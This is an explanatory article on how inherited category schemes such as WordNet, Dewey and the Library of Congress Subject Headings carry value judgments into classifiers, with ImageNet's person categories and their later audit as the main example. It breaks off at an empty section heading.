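# How inherited label taxonomies carry value judgments into trained models

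## Label taxonomies, WordNet and library subject schemes

Many artificial intelligence systems sort things into categories, assigning a photograph to "dog" or "bus", or a document to "law" or "medicine". Their builders need a list of categories before they can start, and they have often taken it from an older scheme made for other work, such as a dictionary or a library catalogue.

In September 2019, people were uploading selfies to *ImageNet Roulette*, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford that put a word or phrase on every face it detected. *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (The New Daily, 2019) reported that the site labelled one man a "non-smoker", although a selfie is poor evidence of whether somebody smokes. The label was available because the word has an entry in WordNet, a database of English begun at Princeton University in the 1980s. The categories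 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came from WordNet, and Crawford and Paglen trained their program on the ones that describe people. Fortune (2019) reported that the site had 2,500 available labels and that people with darker skin had received "wrongdoer, offender" and "convict". Crawford and Paglen had meant the site as a provocation, and they took it offline on 27 September 2019.

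### Labels, taxonomies and supervised learning

A label is the name of a category that someone attaches to an example, such as "apple" on a photograph of an apple. A label taxonomy is the fixed list of categories, often arranged as a tree, from which the makers of a dataset draw its labels. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) describes a collection of training images as three layers: the taxonomy as a whole, its individual categories, and the individual labeled pictures. In a tree, the links between levels are usually is-a relations, which place a narrower category under a broader one, as in "coffee table is a table" (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019).

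In supervised learning, developers train a program on labelled examples. To build one that tells apples from oranges, they collect thousands of pictures of each fruit and label them. For each picture, the program computes a score for every category on its list. A training procedure compares the scores with the human label and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the labelled category would score higher next time. After many rounds, the right category tends to score highest for new pictures too. The result is a trained model, and a model that assigns things to categories is a classifier.

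In the standard design of the 2010s, such a model learns a category only through the examples. The word "apple" is just a position in a list. If the developers swapped the words "apple" and "orange" throughout the dataset, training would run exactly as before and the model would call every apple an orange. The dictionary definition of the word plays no part in the calculation, and neither does anything a person knows about when the word is fair, rude or out of date. (Definitions can still matter earlier, when human workers read them to decide which pictures fit.)

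The list of labels also limits the answers a model can give. A model with only the categories apple and orange will label a photograph of a bicycle as one or the other, unless its developers have included a way to give no answer. Such a list is called a closed label set. Whoever chooses it therefore decides much about the model's output before anyone collects a picture.

### WordNet

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton, including George A. Miller, began WordNet in 1985 as an aid for searching dictionaries by concept. Alphabetical order puts together words that are spelled alike and scatters words with related meanings, as *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explained. The group then took on the more ambitious goal of testing psychologists' theories about how people store words in memory against the whole common vocabulary. Psychologists had typically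 tried each theory on fifty or a hundred words.

Miller (1995) presented WordNet as a resource for computer programs that process language. It then held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. Miller's group built it for programs as well as human readers, but they intended those programs to work with text, for instance to determine which of a word's several senses a sentence uses.

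The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. "Board" can mean a piece of wood or a group of people, and WordNet separates the two by listing {board, plank} and {board, committee}. When no suitable synonym exists, the lexicographers add a short definition, called a gloss. For example, the entry for "board" in the sense of a lodger's paid meals is {board, (a person's meals, provided regularly for money)}.

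Miller and colleagues distinguished a constructive theory, which would let someone construct a concept from its entry, from a differential theory, which only lets someone tell concepts apart. Synsets serve the second, more modest purpose. They "merely signify that the concepts exist", and a user who knows English recognises the concept from the words. Even the gloss is meant to separate one sense from another, not to teach a new concept.

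The is-a relation joins noun synsets into a hierarchy. Its test is a linguistic one: a concept *x* goes under a concept *y* if native speakers of English accept the sentence "An *x* is a (kind of) *y*". One harmless branch runs as follows, with each arrow standing for "is a kind of":

oak → tree → plant → organism

The relation is transitive, so an oak is an organism even though no direct link joins the two. It runs only one way, since a plant is not a kind of oak. Properties also pass down the links, which programmers call inheritance. Whatever is true of plants in general is true of trees, so the entry for "tree" only has to add what distinguishes trees from other plants. In the database, each link is a pointer from one synset to another that software can follow up or down. Few branches have more than about a dozen levels.

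WordNet's noun hierarchy describes English speech and is not meant as a scientific account of the world. Miller and colleagues noted that botanists have little use for the word "tree", which cuts across the botanical groups, and that the same plant may grow into a tall tree in one climate and little more than a bush in another. The psychology behind the hierarchy was also in dispute. In 1969 Collins and Quillian found that people took less time to confirm "A canary can sing" than "A canary can fly", and longest to confirm "A canary has skin". They inferred that people store skin with "animal" and retrieve it for canaries by moving up the hierarchy. Later experiments fitted this model badly. People confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", though both are one step from "bird". Many psychologists concluded that memory for nouns does not work by inheritance. The WordNet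 group kept the hierarchy and argued that reaction times reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean. That may be right, but the hierarchy then rests on a theoretical choice as well as on the speech of English speakers.

WordNet puts words for people in the same structure as words for plants. *ImageNet Roulette* printed the is-a path for many of its labels, and the path for "pharmacist" was person, adult, professional, health professional, pharmacist. Most nouns have a single parent, but "hatmaker" had two paths, one through "creator" and "maker" and the other through "capitalist", "businessperson" and "merchant". Volunteers maintain Open English Wordnet, which is derived from WordNet and whose latest release is dated 31 December 2025.

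### Library classifications: one place for each book

Libraries use two kinds of category scheme, which are easy to confuse. A classification gives each book one place in an ordered system, which determines where the library shelves it. Subject headings describe what the book is about, and one book can have several.

The Dewey Decimal Classification is the older of the two big American classifications. Melvil Dewey worked it out in 1873 for the library of Amherst College in Massachusetts and published it in 1876 as *A Classification and Subject Index*. He divided the library into nine classes, each class into nine divisions and each division into nine sections, with a zero for works too general to fit any of the nine. Class 5 is natural science, division 51 is mathematics and section 513 is geometry, so every book on geometry got the number 513. Many libraries of the time numbered books by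 physical shelf and had to renumber them when the collection grew. Dewey numbered books by subject, so libraries could move them without renumbering.

Dewey wrote that a satisfactory classification of all knowledge was impossible and that he had attempted "nothing of the kind". Where theory and usefulness conflicted, he chose usefulness. He admitted that dividing every subject into exactly nine parts was absurd in theory, but he kept the division because the decimal notation allowed nine as easily as fewer. Chess and the entire history of England each got one section, though he recommended a fourth digit for subjects that needed more room. When a book could go in two places, he asked which readers would find it most useful, so a history of mathematics went with mathematics. Cross-references in the catalogue covered a book's other subjects.

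The modern Dewey system still sorts books first by discipline, or field of study, under ten main classes. *The Dewey Decimal Classification* (Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz, 2009) reports that libraries in 138 countries were using it. The Library of Congress decided to create its own classification after it moved into a new building in 1897. That system also sorts by discipline, so a single topic ends up in many places. The library of West Texas A&M University tells its readers that a book on Texas might be shelved under law, medicine or history, depending on how the author approaches the state.

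### Subject headings: several terms for each book

Subject headings make up for some of that scattering. A subject heading is an approved term that tells a catalogue user what a work is about, wherever the work stands on the shelves. The Library of Congress Subject Headings, or LCSH, are the best-known list. An example from the *Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH)* entry of ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, shows the difference from a classification. Cataloguers gave Ian Cornelius's book *Meaning and Method in Information Studies* three headings: "Information science—Methodology", "Hermeneutics" and "Information science—United States—Methodology". A classification would have had to choose one place. (The example also shows that cataloguers make mistakes. Cornelius was a professor in Dublin, and the book is not about the United States.)

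LCSH is a controlled vocabulary, a list of approved terms that cataloguers must use in place of free wording. Librarianship Studies' *Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2017) explains that the list's editors choose one word or phrase for each concept and turn its synonyms into references to it. A reader who finds the right heading therefore finds all the books under it, whatever words their authors used, but somebody has to choose the approved term. Entries also point to broader, narrower and related headings. For example, "Information science" has "Communication" above it and "Bioinformatics" among the headings below. These links look like WordNet's is-a relations but are looser, because a narrower heading need not be a kind of the broader one. "Women in information science" is also listed under "Information science", though it is not a kind of information science.

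The English librarian E. Wyndham Hulme formulated the principle of literary warrant in 1911: a subject heading is justified only when published works on the subject exist. Applied to wording, it means that a heading should use the terms found in those works. The Library of Congress relies largely on works in its own collection. The reference article *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)* also lists user, scientific, educational and cultural warrant, each of which would have the cataloguer defer to a different authority. The choice matters most for headings about groups of people, because the books on a group may use words that its members reject. Librarians have disputed such headings for decades.

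Lois Mai Chan, who wrote the standard textbook on LCSH, traces it to the summer of 1898, when staff at the Library of Congress began adapting an American Library Association list meant for small and medium-sized libraries. They bound copies with enough blank leaves to triple the size of the volume and added new subjects as they came up. The Library intended the result for its own catalogue, but from 1902 it sold printed catalogue cards bearing the headings to other libraries, and LCSH became the common standard in settings far beyond its original design. By 2022 it had 382,713 headings. ISKO reports that defenders excuse the headings on the grounds that the Library made them for one collection and others chose to adopt them. ISKO replies that explaining how the system got this way does not show that it works well.

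### Recording a word and applying it

The word "snob" belongs in an English dictionary because people use it and readers may want to look it up. Lexicographers can define it without making a claim about any particular person. In ImageNet, however, Crawford and Paglen found the label "snob" on a photograph of a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, one arm around her pregnant stomach. Labelling her photograph this way is a claim about her, and a classifier that developers train on such pictures will apply the word to strangers.

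Even a clear, inoffensive label can be a problem if a photograph can't show whether it applies. A saved page of *ImageNet Roulette* output includes the labels "color-blind person", defined as "a person unable to distinguish differences in hue", and "term infant", defined as an infant born between 37 and 42 completed weeks of gestation. A photograph of a face contains almost no evidence of either. Yang and colleagues, who include some of ImageNet's creators, make the same point with "philanthropist", and they warn that a label's being inoffensive does not make it possible, useful or ethical to infer from a picture. WordNet includes words because English speakers use them, whether or not they describe something visible.

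Dictionaries also leave a lot to the reader. Miller and colleagues joked that an ordinary definition assumes "the reader is not an idiot, a Martian, or a computer", since it does not specify which sense of "plant" a tree falls under. WordNet's pointers specify the sense, but its makers deliberately left out the general knowledge that people bring to a word, because they had to draw a line somewhere between a dictionary and an encyclopedia. A person who looks up "snob" has usually just come across the word in a sentence and can see who is using it, about whom and in what spirit, while an image classifier has only the image and the list of labels.

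Completeness is likewise useful in a dictionary but can be harmful in a closed label set. A good dictionary covers rare, technical and cruel words, which do no harm to people who never look them up. In a closed label set, each of those words is a possible label for every photograph. Dewey had already drawn this distinction for his own purposes. He wanted an index of the subjects on which people write books, not "a Dictionary of all the nouns in the language".

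Library categories are in some ways better suited to prediction. A cataloguer assigns a number or heading after examining the book, so the evidence for the label is in the text, where a program can read it too. But the program is partly learning the scheme's conventions. If a developer trains it on Dewey numbers and it files a history of mathematics under history, the training procedure will count an error, although the answer is wrong only by Dewey's convention about which readers to serve. Headings raise a different problem, because a book with three headings may also cover other subjects. Headings also describe the subjects of works, so a developer who uses them to sort people, or the things people write about themselves, is making a kind of claim that the cataloguers did not make.

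Dataset builders can still borrow labels from existing taxonomies. Labels such as "oak" or "coffee table" are easy to apply, because a picture usually shows what the word requires and a mistake insults nobody. Some labels for people, such as "scuba diver", are nearly as easy. Others depend on facts that only a document could supply. ImageNet, for example, had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor".

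## Where a category scheme holds a value judgment

A value judgment here means a stance on what is normal, good, shameful or worth distinguishing. One is easy to see in "wrongdoer", a label that *ImageNet Roulette* put on strangers' faces. Most are harder to see because they lie in how the makers of a scheme arranged its categories, or in what they left out.

Librarians were arguing about value judgments in category schemes long before anyone trained a classifier on WordNet's categories. The best-known critic is Sanford Berman, an American cataloguer who worked at the University of Zambia's library from 1968 to 1970. There he came across the word "kaffir", which Zambians consider a racial slur, in the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH). In 1971 he published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, in which he reviewed the headings about people and proposed remedies. Knowlton (2005), in *Three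 Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, counted 225 headings that Berman wanted to change. Many of the headings quoted below come from the list as Berman found it, and the Library of Congress has since reworded or dropped a good number of them.

### Six places where a judgment can sit

Critics of a category scheme usually start with its names. Some names are plainly insulting, but others carry a judgment while sounding neutral. In the entry *Jewish Question*, Berman (1971) conceded that the term might seem bland and neutral, but pointed out that Jews had not posed the question. The majority peoples of Europe had, because they wanted to know what to do with Jews who had lived among them for centuries, and their answers included expulsion and extermination. A cataloguer who used the heading was therefore adopting the persecutors' account of what the problem was. Berman thought many other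 bad headings could be reworded, but he wanted this one deleted.

A definition can carry a judgment even when the name is acceptable. In LCSH the closest thing to a definition is the scope note, which tells cataloguers when to use a heading. A later note for "Blacks", which Knowlton reproduces, told cataloguers to leave the heading off works about countries where most people are black, unless the work discussed black people apart from the country's other groups. A book on social conditions in Liberia would go under Liberia, just as one on Norway goes under Norway. The rule reflects a judgment about when race is worth mentioning. It is also close to what Berman had asked for, so a judgment in a definition need not be a bad one.

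A category's position can carry a value judgment even when its name is neutral. The library scholar Hope Olson points out in *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries* (1998) that early editions of the Dewey Decimal Classification put the status of women at number 396, between etiquette and outcast races. These neighbours made the subject look like a curiosity of social custom. Cross-references in LCSH had a similar effect. Readers who looked up "Rogues and vagabonds" found a reference to "Gipsies", and Tignor's *Critical Cataloging* reproduces an entry on "Idiocy" in which Berman objects to a link between that heading and "Epilepsy".

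A book on a shelf can stand beside only two others, as Olson notes, so numbering subjects in a single row has to separate many related ones and bring some unrelated ones together. A link from a broader to a narrower category is better evidence of a value judgment than adjacency is, because somebody chose it. The librarian Joan Marshall, in *LC labeling*, found that LCSH placed male homosexuals and lesbians under "sexual deviations". In WordNet, where properties pass down the is-a links, a placement like that would describe every member of the group as sexually deviant.

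How finely a scheme divides a subject depends on which distinctions its makers thought mattered. LCSH once had a heading "Intelligence levels" with subdivisions for only five peoples: Chinese, Javanese, Jews, "Negroes" and Shilluks, who live in what is now South Sudan. No single subdivision was wrong, since a book on any of these groups might exist, but listing only these five made their intelligence look like a special topic. Berman's remedy was to add many more groups. Division can also be too coarse. Olson reports that the Library of Congress Classification gave individual North American and European countries their own volumes for law in the 1960s and 1970s, while a single volume for Asia, Eurasia, Africa, the Pacific and Antarctica followed in 1993. There may be an innocent reason, since a library that serves the American legislature will own more American law than Indonesian law, but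 a library in Jakarta that adopts the scheme also gets its coarser division of Asian law.

A category scheme can also hold a value judgment in its unmarked default. Linguists call a term marked when it has an extra element that singles out a special case, as "male nurse" does beside "nurse". Park and Tosaka (2026) note in *Marking Gender* that LCSH has "Women accountants" but no "Male accountants". A book about male accountants has to go under "Accountants", so the same heading serves for men and for the whole profession. Sometimes women are the default, as with "Male high school teachers", which has no matching heading for women. Overall, though, LCSH marks women far more often. Park and Tosaka cite a search by Amanda Ros, published in 2019, that found 4,056 terms containing "women" and 444 containing "men".

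A count like that measures the imbalance but doesn't explain it. The headings may reflect what gets published, if authors write books about women accountants as a group but hardly ever about male accountants as a group. The effect on readers is the same whatever the cause. Drabinski's *Representing Normal* points out that the default group also becomes hard to look up. LCSH has "African American accountants" but no "White accountants", so a historian who wants to study how white accountants kept others out of the profession has no heading to search.

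Finally, a scheme can hold a value judgment in what it omits. *Sources of Change for Modern Knowledge Organization Systems* (Lauruhn and Groth, 2016) summarises a 2015 paper by Green on how Dewey represents the Indigenous peoples of the United States. The scheme might have a category for a people as an ethnic group but none for the same people as a sovereign nation. Ethnic groups and nations don't correspond one to one, because one ethnic group can belong to several federally recognised tribes and one tribe can include several ethnic groups. Still, a scheme with only the ethnic category treats these peoples as populations and leaves out their governments.

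Omissions are hard to document because there is no entry to quote, so a critic needs a second list to compare with the scheme. Olson's project used *A Women's Thesaurus*, a feminist vocabulary from 1987, and linked its terms to Dewey numbers. LLRX's *Classification as Colonization* reports that three quarters of the language LGBTQ+ communities use for themselves is missing from the main American cataloguing system. But a controlled vocabulary leaves out most synonyms by design, so a word can be missing even when another heading covers its subject.

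### Berman's argument about the reader

Besides asking for politer headings, Berman argued that the existing ones contained errors that kept readers from finding books. He criticized the principle that a heading should be the term the reader will look for, which David Haykin, the head of subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, had set out in 1951.

The principle depends on who "the reader" is. Marshall, who supported Berman, pointed out that most libraries use the Library of Congress list rather than choosing headings to suit their own public, because maintaining their own list would cost too much. The list-makers therefore have to imagine one reader for thousands of libraries. Marshall inferred from the headings that this reader was white, Christian, male and heterosexual. For example, the list had "Jews as scientists" but not "Christians as scientists", and "Women as librarians"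 but not "Men as librarians", although librarianship employed many women. She thought that attacks on individual headings were necessary but would not solve the problem, which lay in the assumption about the reader.

In his later work, Berman named three tests for a catalogue entry: readers should be able to understand it and find it, and it should be fair. The tests support each other in many of his cases. In 1967, as publishers reprinted old books for the new courses in Black studies, the Library of Congress introduced the heading "Mammies" for works about Black women under slavery. Marshall asked how a librarian could send a young Black woman to that heading. The word is insulting, and this reader would be unlikely to search for it.

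### Bowker and Star, and Olson

Berman criticised particular headings, while Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a general claim about classification in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They describe an ideal classification as one that sorts by consistent principles, has categories that do not overlap, and covers everything in its field. They had not found a working scheme that met these conditions and doubted that one could exist. The International Classification of Diseases, one of the schemes they studied, uses at least four different principles of sorting. Schemes can also be incomplete for practical reasons. For example, a developer may prefer that nobody records a new species on a valuable building site.

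No category scheme is ideal, so its makers have to decide what to give up, and those decisions favour some people over others. Bowker and Star conclude that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". One of their examples is the American immigration quotas, which sorted applicants by origin and favoured affluent people from Northern and Western Europe. Another is the sorting of students by standardised tests, which recognises some skills and hides others. Part of the danger is that people rarely notice a classification until it fails them, and by then it may be hard to change.

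Their cases cannot establish their claim for every category. They apply it even to the victory of VHS over Betamax videotape. But it is hard to say whose point of view a category such as "oak" silences. The weaker claim, that any large scheme for sorting people will favour someone, is well supported and is enough for most criticism of label taxonomies.

Olson's *The Power to Name* (2002) starts from the idea that people who name things shape how others perceive them. Librarians aim to be neutral, and the categories in their schemes look like plain description because they match what most people in the surrounding culture already think. Mai (2016), in *Marginalization and Exclusion*, quotes Olson as writing that such systems "hide their exclusions under the guise of neutrality". On this view, the belief in neutrality is itself harmful, because people who think a scheme has no point of view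 will not look for one.

Olson tested the idea by closely examining every heading and Dewey number that cataloguers had given to eleven books with a feminist perspective on particular groups, such as Chicanas, working-class women and Jewish women. She found that both systems lacked words for what the books were about, and she suggested better headings and numbers. A review essay also titled *The Power to Name* called her book a polemic but granted that she had shown the bias convincingly. Because she chose the eleven books for their subject, they can't show how common the failure is. There is less evidence for the larger idea that a classification changes how a society thinks. Olson wrote in 2010 that this was harder to assess than society's influence on classification.

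### Words that describe and judge at once

Removing the judgments and keeping the descriptions might solve the problem, but philosophers have long disputed whether this is possible. In 1985 Bernard Williams gave the name "thick" to concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as *coward*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. Calling someone a coward describes how the person behaves in danger and also condemns it. A thin concept such as *good* or *wrong* evaluates a thing but does little to describe it.

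R. M. Hare thought the descriptive meaning of "coward", roughly someone who gives way to fear, could be separated from the disapproval the word also carries. On his account, people who don't share the disapproval could invent a neutral word for exactly the same people. John McDowell replied that they might not be able to. Suppose an outsider learns from examples which acts a community calls cowardly, but doesn't know why its members care. Then a new case comes up, such as a soldier who retreats to save the rest of his unit. Members decide whether "coward" fits by asking whether the retreat was shameful. The outsider can't judge that, and there may be no other feature that all the cowardly acts share and the others lack.

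WordNet defines "coward" as "a person who shows fear or timidity", which leaves out the condemnation the word carries. As a result, the definition fits people nobody would call cowards, such as a firefighter who trembles but goes into the burning building anyway. A reader of English will correct for this without noticing, but someone who labels photographs strictly by the definition will apply a contemptuous word to pictures of frightened people.

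In other words, the descriptive and evaluative meanings can be separated, as Hare described. LCSH replaced "Gipsies" with "Romanies", which names the same people. "Native" is an intermediate case. Berman's entry *Native Races* cites a dictionary that defines a native as "one born in a place" and adds a connotation of non-European origin. The entry also quotes a South African short story in which a character explains that you are a native because you carry a pass and can't vote. A white person born in Johannesburg was not a "native" in that sense, so a cataloguer who kept only the descriptive part, "born there", would change who belongs to the category.

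Whether a label's description can be separated from its value judgment is best settled word by word. If a neutral term picks out the same people, renaming the label may be enough. If the judgment helps decide who belongs, as with "coward" or "snob", it will still affect who gets the label after the name changes. Whether some very long neutral description could always match a thick concept in principle remains an open question. Someone writing a list of labels needs to know whether people can apply the description consistently without relying on the judgment.

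### The case for the cataloguers

Berman's admirers sometimes underrate his critics' arguments. J. M. Perreault, a librarian in Alabama, made the fullest case against him when the two debated in *A Dialogue on the Subject Catalogue* (Perreault and Berman, 1984). Perreault admired Berman's eye for mistakes and thought many of his replacements reasonable. But he insisted that a subject heading is a code for a set of documents, not ordinary language, and that its main purpose is to lead readers to the right ones. Perreault, a Catholic, was amused that the British Museum's catalogue listed his church as "Rome, Church of", but the wording did not matter much to him as long as the works under the heading were by or about the Catholic Church.

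Perreault also asked who decides what is offensive. Some Finns might prefer a name derived from "Suomi", their word for Finland. Must a cataloguer find out before shelving the book? Groups that others call terrorists would choose a flattering name for themselves, and a catalogue that always deferred to self-description would have to use it. Berman had no general rule for such cases. Perreault noticed that Berman let living groups name themselves, even against majority usage, but entered dead authors under whatever name had become predominant. Changing headings one at a time, out of sympathy, could also make the whole list less predictable, and readers depend on that predictability.

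Some evaluative categories are accurate, and a neutral substitute would be worse. The LCSH heading "Genocide" condemns what it describes, but it also distinguishes the deliberate destruction of a people from deaths by famine or plague. Replacing it with "Mass mortality" would mix books on these subjects together and hide the fact that somebody was responsible. Bowker and Star give a similar case from the history of death statistics, where by 1930 the official categories classed the starvation of an adult as a misfortune and the starvation of a child as homicide. That distinction reflects a moral judgment about who owes food to whom, and few people would want to remove it.

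The Library of Congress relied on literary warrant, the rule that headings follow the terms in published works. In 1971 Eugene Frosio, one of its principal cataloguers, answered a proposal to replace "massacre" with "incident" in the classification of American Indian history. He wrote that the Library named events as authorities in the field did, not according to what was "polite or ideal". Recording a term does not endorse it. "Yellow peril" was a racist idea about East Asia, but people wrote books about it, and a historian of racism needs to find them. Perreault observed that some on Berman's political side would keep such headings, with dates, as evidence of what people once thought.

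The weak point in this defence is the choice of authorities. Marshall noted that the Library's classification used "massacre" for the killing of colonists at Natchez in 1729. Its subject heading for Wounded Knee, where the US Cavalry killed Lakota people in 1890, was "Wounded Knee Creek, Battle of". Either the Library had consulted different authorities for the two events or it had applied the rule unevenly. Olson adds that publishing is selective, so a scheme that follows the published record inherits the preferences of those who chose what to publish. Literary warrant lets a cataloguer use a term without agreeing with it, but that doesn't make the term neutral.

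Perreault's question about who speaks for a group is harder to answer. Green describes one procedure, in which Dewey's editors would have Indigenous communities vet proposed changes to the categories that describe them. This is better than guessing, but members of a community can disagree, and someone still has to choose whom to ask.

### Which value, for whom, in what use

People who work with datasets have adopted the claim that neutrality is impossible. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) advises readers that taking no position on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking a position. If that is right, every taxonomy of people contains a value judgment, so containing one cannot count against any particular taxonomy. The scholar Melanie Feinberg, whom Mai quotes, drew this conclusion about Dewey in 2011. She accepted that it could not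 avoid having a point of view and objected only that it did not acknowledge one.

It is reasonable to ask editors to disclose their value judgments, but disclosure is not enough. A list would still be wrong if its editors declared that they considered epilepsy a form of idiocy. A critic has to name the judgment, explain why it is mistaken, and show whom it harms when people use the scheme for a particular purpose. Some complaints will fail this test. Green reviewed the charges of bias against Dewey and thought that some perhaps rested on misunderstanding, while others pointed to things the editors could improve.

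Whether a category holds a value judgment can change over time. In 1971 Berman suggested that "Mental retardation" might be a better heading than "Mental deficiency", but in 2010 the US Congress replaced "mental retardation" in federal health, education and labour law because it too had become an insult. It can also depend on how the category is used. The heading "Women accountants" helps a student writing about women's entry into the profession, and deleting it would mix those books in with all the others on accountants. Adding "Male accountants" to the catalogue is probably a better fix. If a developer uses "Accountants" and "Women accountants" as labels for sorting people's biographies, the labels make gender part of the occupation only for women, and the distinction no longer helps any student.

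## How WordNet's person categories became ImageNet labels

ImageNet's makers used nouns from WordNet as labels for photographs. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid people to check that the pictures matched. They started with animals and things. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes twelve branches of the WordNet hierarchy, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. None of these branches covered people. The full dataset later had 21,841 categories and about 14 million images. Of those categories, 2,832 belonged to the person subtree, which is everything under the WordNet synset "person".

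### Choosing the nouns

WordNet had two advantages as a source of image labels. It separates the senses of a word, so pictures of river banks would not be mixed with pictures of financial banks. It is also much more detailed than the labels people volunteer. In the online game ESP, two players tried to type the same word for a picture, and mostly settled on general words such as "bird". With WordNet, Deng and colleagues could collect 147 categories of dog. They planned to illustrate most of its roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

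ImageNet's plan included WordNet's nouns by default. "Debtor" is a reasonable dictionary entry, but because it is a noun, the plan also called for several hundred photographs of debtors.

According to Yang and colleagues, the team tried to remove offensive categories by dropping every synset whose gloss, or short definition, contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This caught only synsets where a lexicographer had written a warning, and WordNet's glosses are meant to tell one sense from another. The gloss for "traitor", "someone who betrays his country by committing treason", is condemning but contains none of the four words. A slur can also pass the filter if its gloss only says which people it refers to.

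Synsets caused a further problem because each has one gloss for all its synonyms. The entry for "pharmacist" on the saved *ImageNet Roulette* page also lists "pill pusher", but its gloss describes a health professional who prepares and dispenses drugs. Crawford and Paglen found a category that grouped "alcoholic" and "dipsomaniac" with "boozer", "lush" and "souse". Lexicographers have good reason to group these words, since they refer to the same people. But a filter that searches only the gloss can miss an insult among the synonyms, and deleting the whole synset removes the neutral term too.

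### Searching for pictures

For each category, Deng and colleagues queried several search engines with every synonym in the synset. To get more results, they added the name of the parent category if it appeared in the gloss, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Under these rules, the pictures for "pharmacist" would have come partly from a search for "pharmacist health professional" and partly from a search for "pill pusher". An insulting synonym could therefore influence which pictures a category received, even if nobody used it as the label.

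Search engines in 2009 could not analyse the content of images well, and Yang and colleagues explain in a September 2019 post about their audit that the engines relied mostly on captions and tags. If a father posts a picture of his son with the caption "what a loser", a search for "loser" may return it with no sign that he was joking. Something like this may explain why Crawford and Paglen found a photograph of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", though that is a guess.

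Image search gave many ImageNet categories an appearance that was not part of their WordNet definitions. Searching for a word that has no typical picture still returns pictures, and the highest-ranked ones tend to be the most distinctive. WordNet defines a Bahamian as a native or inhabitant of the Bahamas, but ImageNet's pictures of Bahamians mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Words for religions have the same problem, according to Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*. Stock photography makes the problem worse, since photographers selling pictures of abstract ideas have to use signs that buyers will recognise.

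### Paying workers to confirm the matches

Only about a tenth of the search results were correct, so the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate images. A worker saw the name and WordNet definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, then clicked on the pictures that showed that category.

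Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. To measure difficulty, Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on each picture in a small sample. From these votes they estimated how likely a picture was to belong to the category after any combination of yes and no answers. Three unopposed yes votes gave a probability of 0.99 for "cat" but only 0.90 for "Burmese cat". When a separate group checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles, 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

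Majority voting works well for a label like "Burmese cat". Some workers will mistake a Siamese for a Burmese, but they will do so on different pictures, so the majority will usually be right. If the workers disagree, a breeder could settle the question. Voting doesn't help when most workers share a mistaken idea. If most of them picture a Bahamian in costume, they will approve the costumed pictures and pass over a woman in jeans at a bus stop in Nassau, and adding more voters will only make the result look more certain. For a word like "snob", the picture may not show anything that could make the label correct.

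The form of the question also affected the labels. Workers were given a word and looked for pictures that fitted it, instead of choosing a word for the person in a photograph. Yang and colleagues note that people tend to answer yes to questions of this kind. A worker who would never call a stranger a loser might still, when given the word "loser", click on the picture that seemed to fit it best.

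Deng and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. When no picture for a category won a majority of workers' votes, they concluded that the category could not easily be illustrated. This safeguard failed because each category had, on average, more than 10,000 candidate pictures. If a majority wrongly approved 2% of them, the category would still get 200 pictures. Yang and colleagues found that many hard-to-illustrate categories had stayed in the dataset because a few images had passed.

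### The audit of the person categories

Yang and colleagues, who include Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li from the original team, began their audit in September 2018. They had twelve graduate students in their department, from four countries, mark each of the 2,832 person categories as safe, sensitive or offensive. The students judged only the words and definitions, not the pictures. Every category was marked offensive by default, and students were told to mark a category as offensive or sensitive if they could think of any reason not to include it.

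Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. The sensitive group was much broader and covered words that could cause offence if someone applied them wrongly, including words for nationality, religion, politics and sex. Examples in the instructions included "Russian", "Christian" and "Woman". The sensitive group also included words with bad connotations, such as "thief".

The students judged 1,593 categories unsafe, and these contained 600,040 images. Most of these categories were words that people can use politely but that a program should not attach to strangers, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". The team reported in a September 2019 post that 2,394 categories were marked safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 marked offensive. The other 1,155 unsafe categories were marked only as sensitive.

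Yang and colleagues next tested which of the 1,239 safe categories a picture could show. They used imageability, a measure from the psychology of language defined as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Mechanical Turk workers rated each category from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The researchers included twenty test items with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "irreligionist", and threw out the ratings of workers who did badly on them. They kept collecting ratings for a category until three new ones in a row fell close to the average of the earlier ones. Categories needed a mean of 8.8 ratings each.

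The median score was 2.60, and 158 categories scored 4 or more. The researchers chose 4 as the cut-off after looking at the results, and they say others may adjust it. "Cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20) did not.

| Result of the audit | Categories | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 | orphan, separatist |
| Safe, imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 | vegetarian, policyholder |
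| Safe, imageability 4 or above | 158 | 133,697 | gymnast, trumpeter |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 | |

Yang and colleagues recommended removing the unsafe categories and not training models on those with low imageability. ImageNet's maintainers later removed both groups from the full dataset.

### Weaknesses in the two filters

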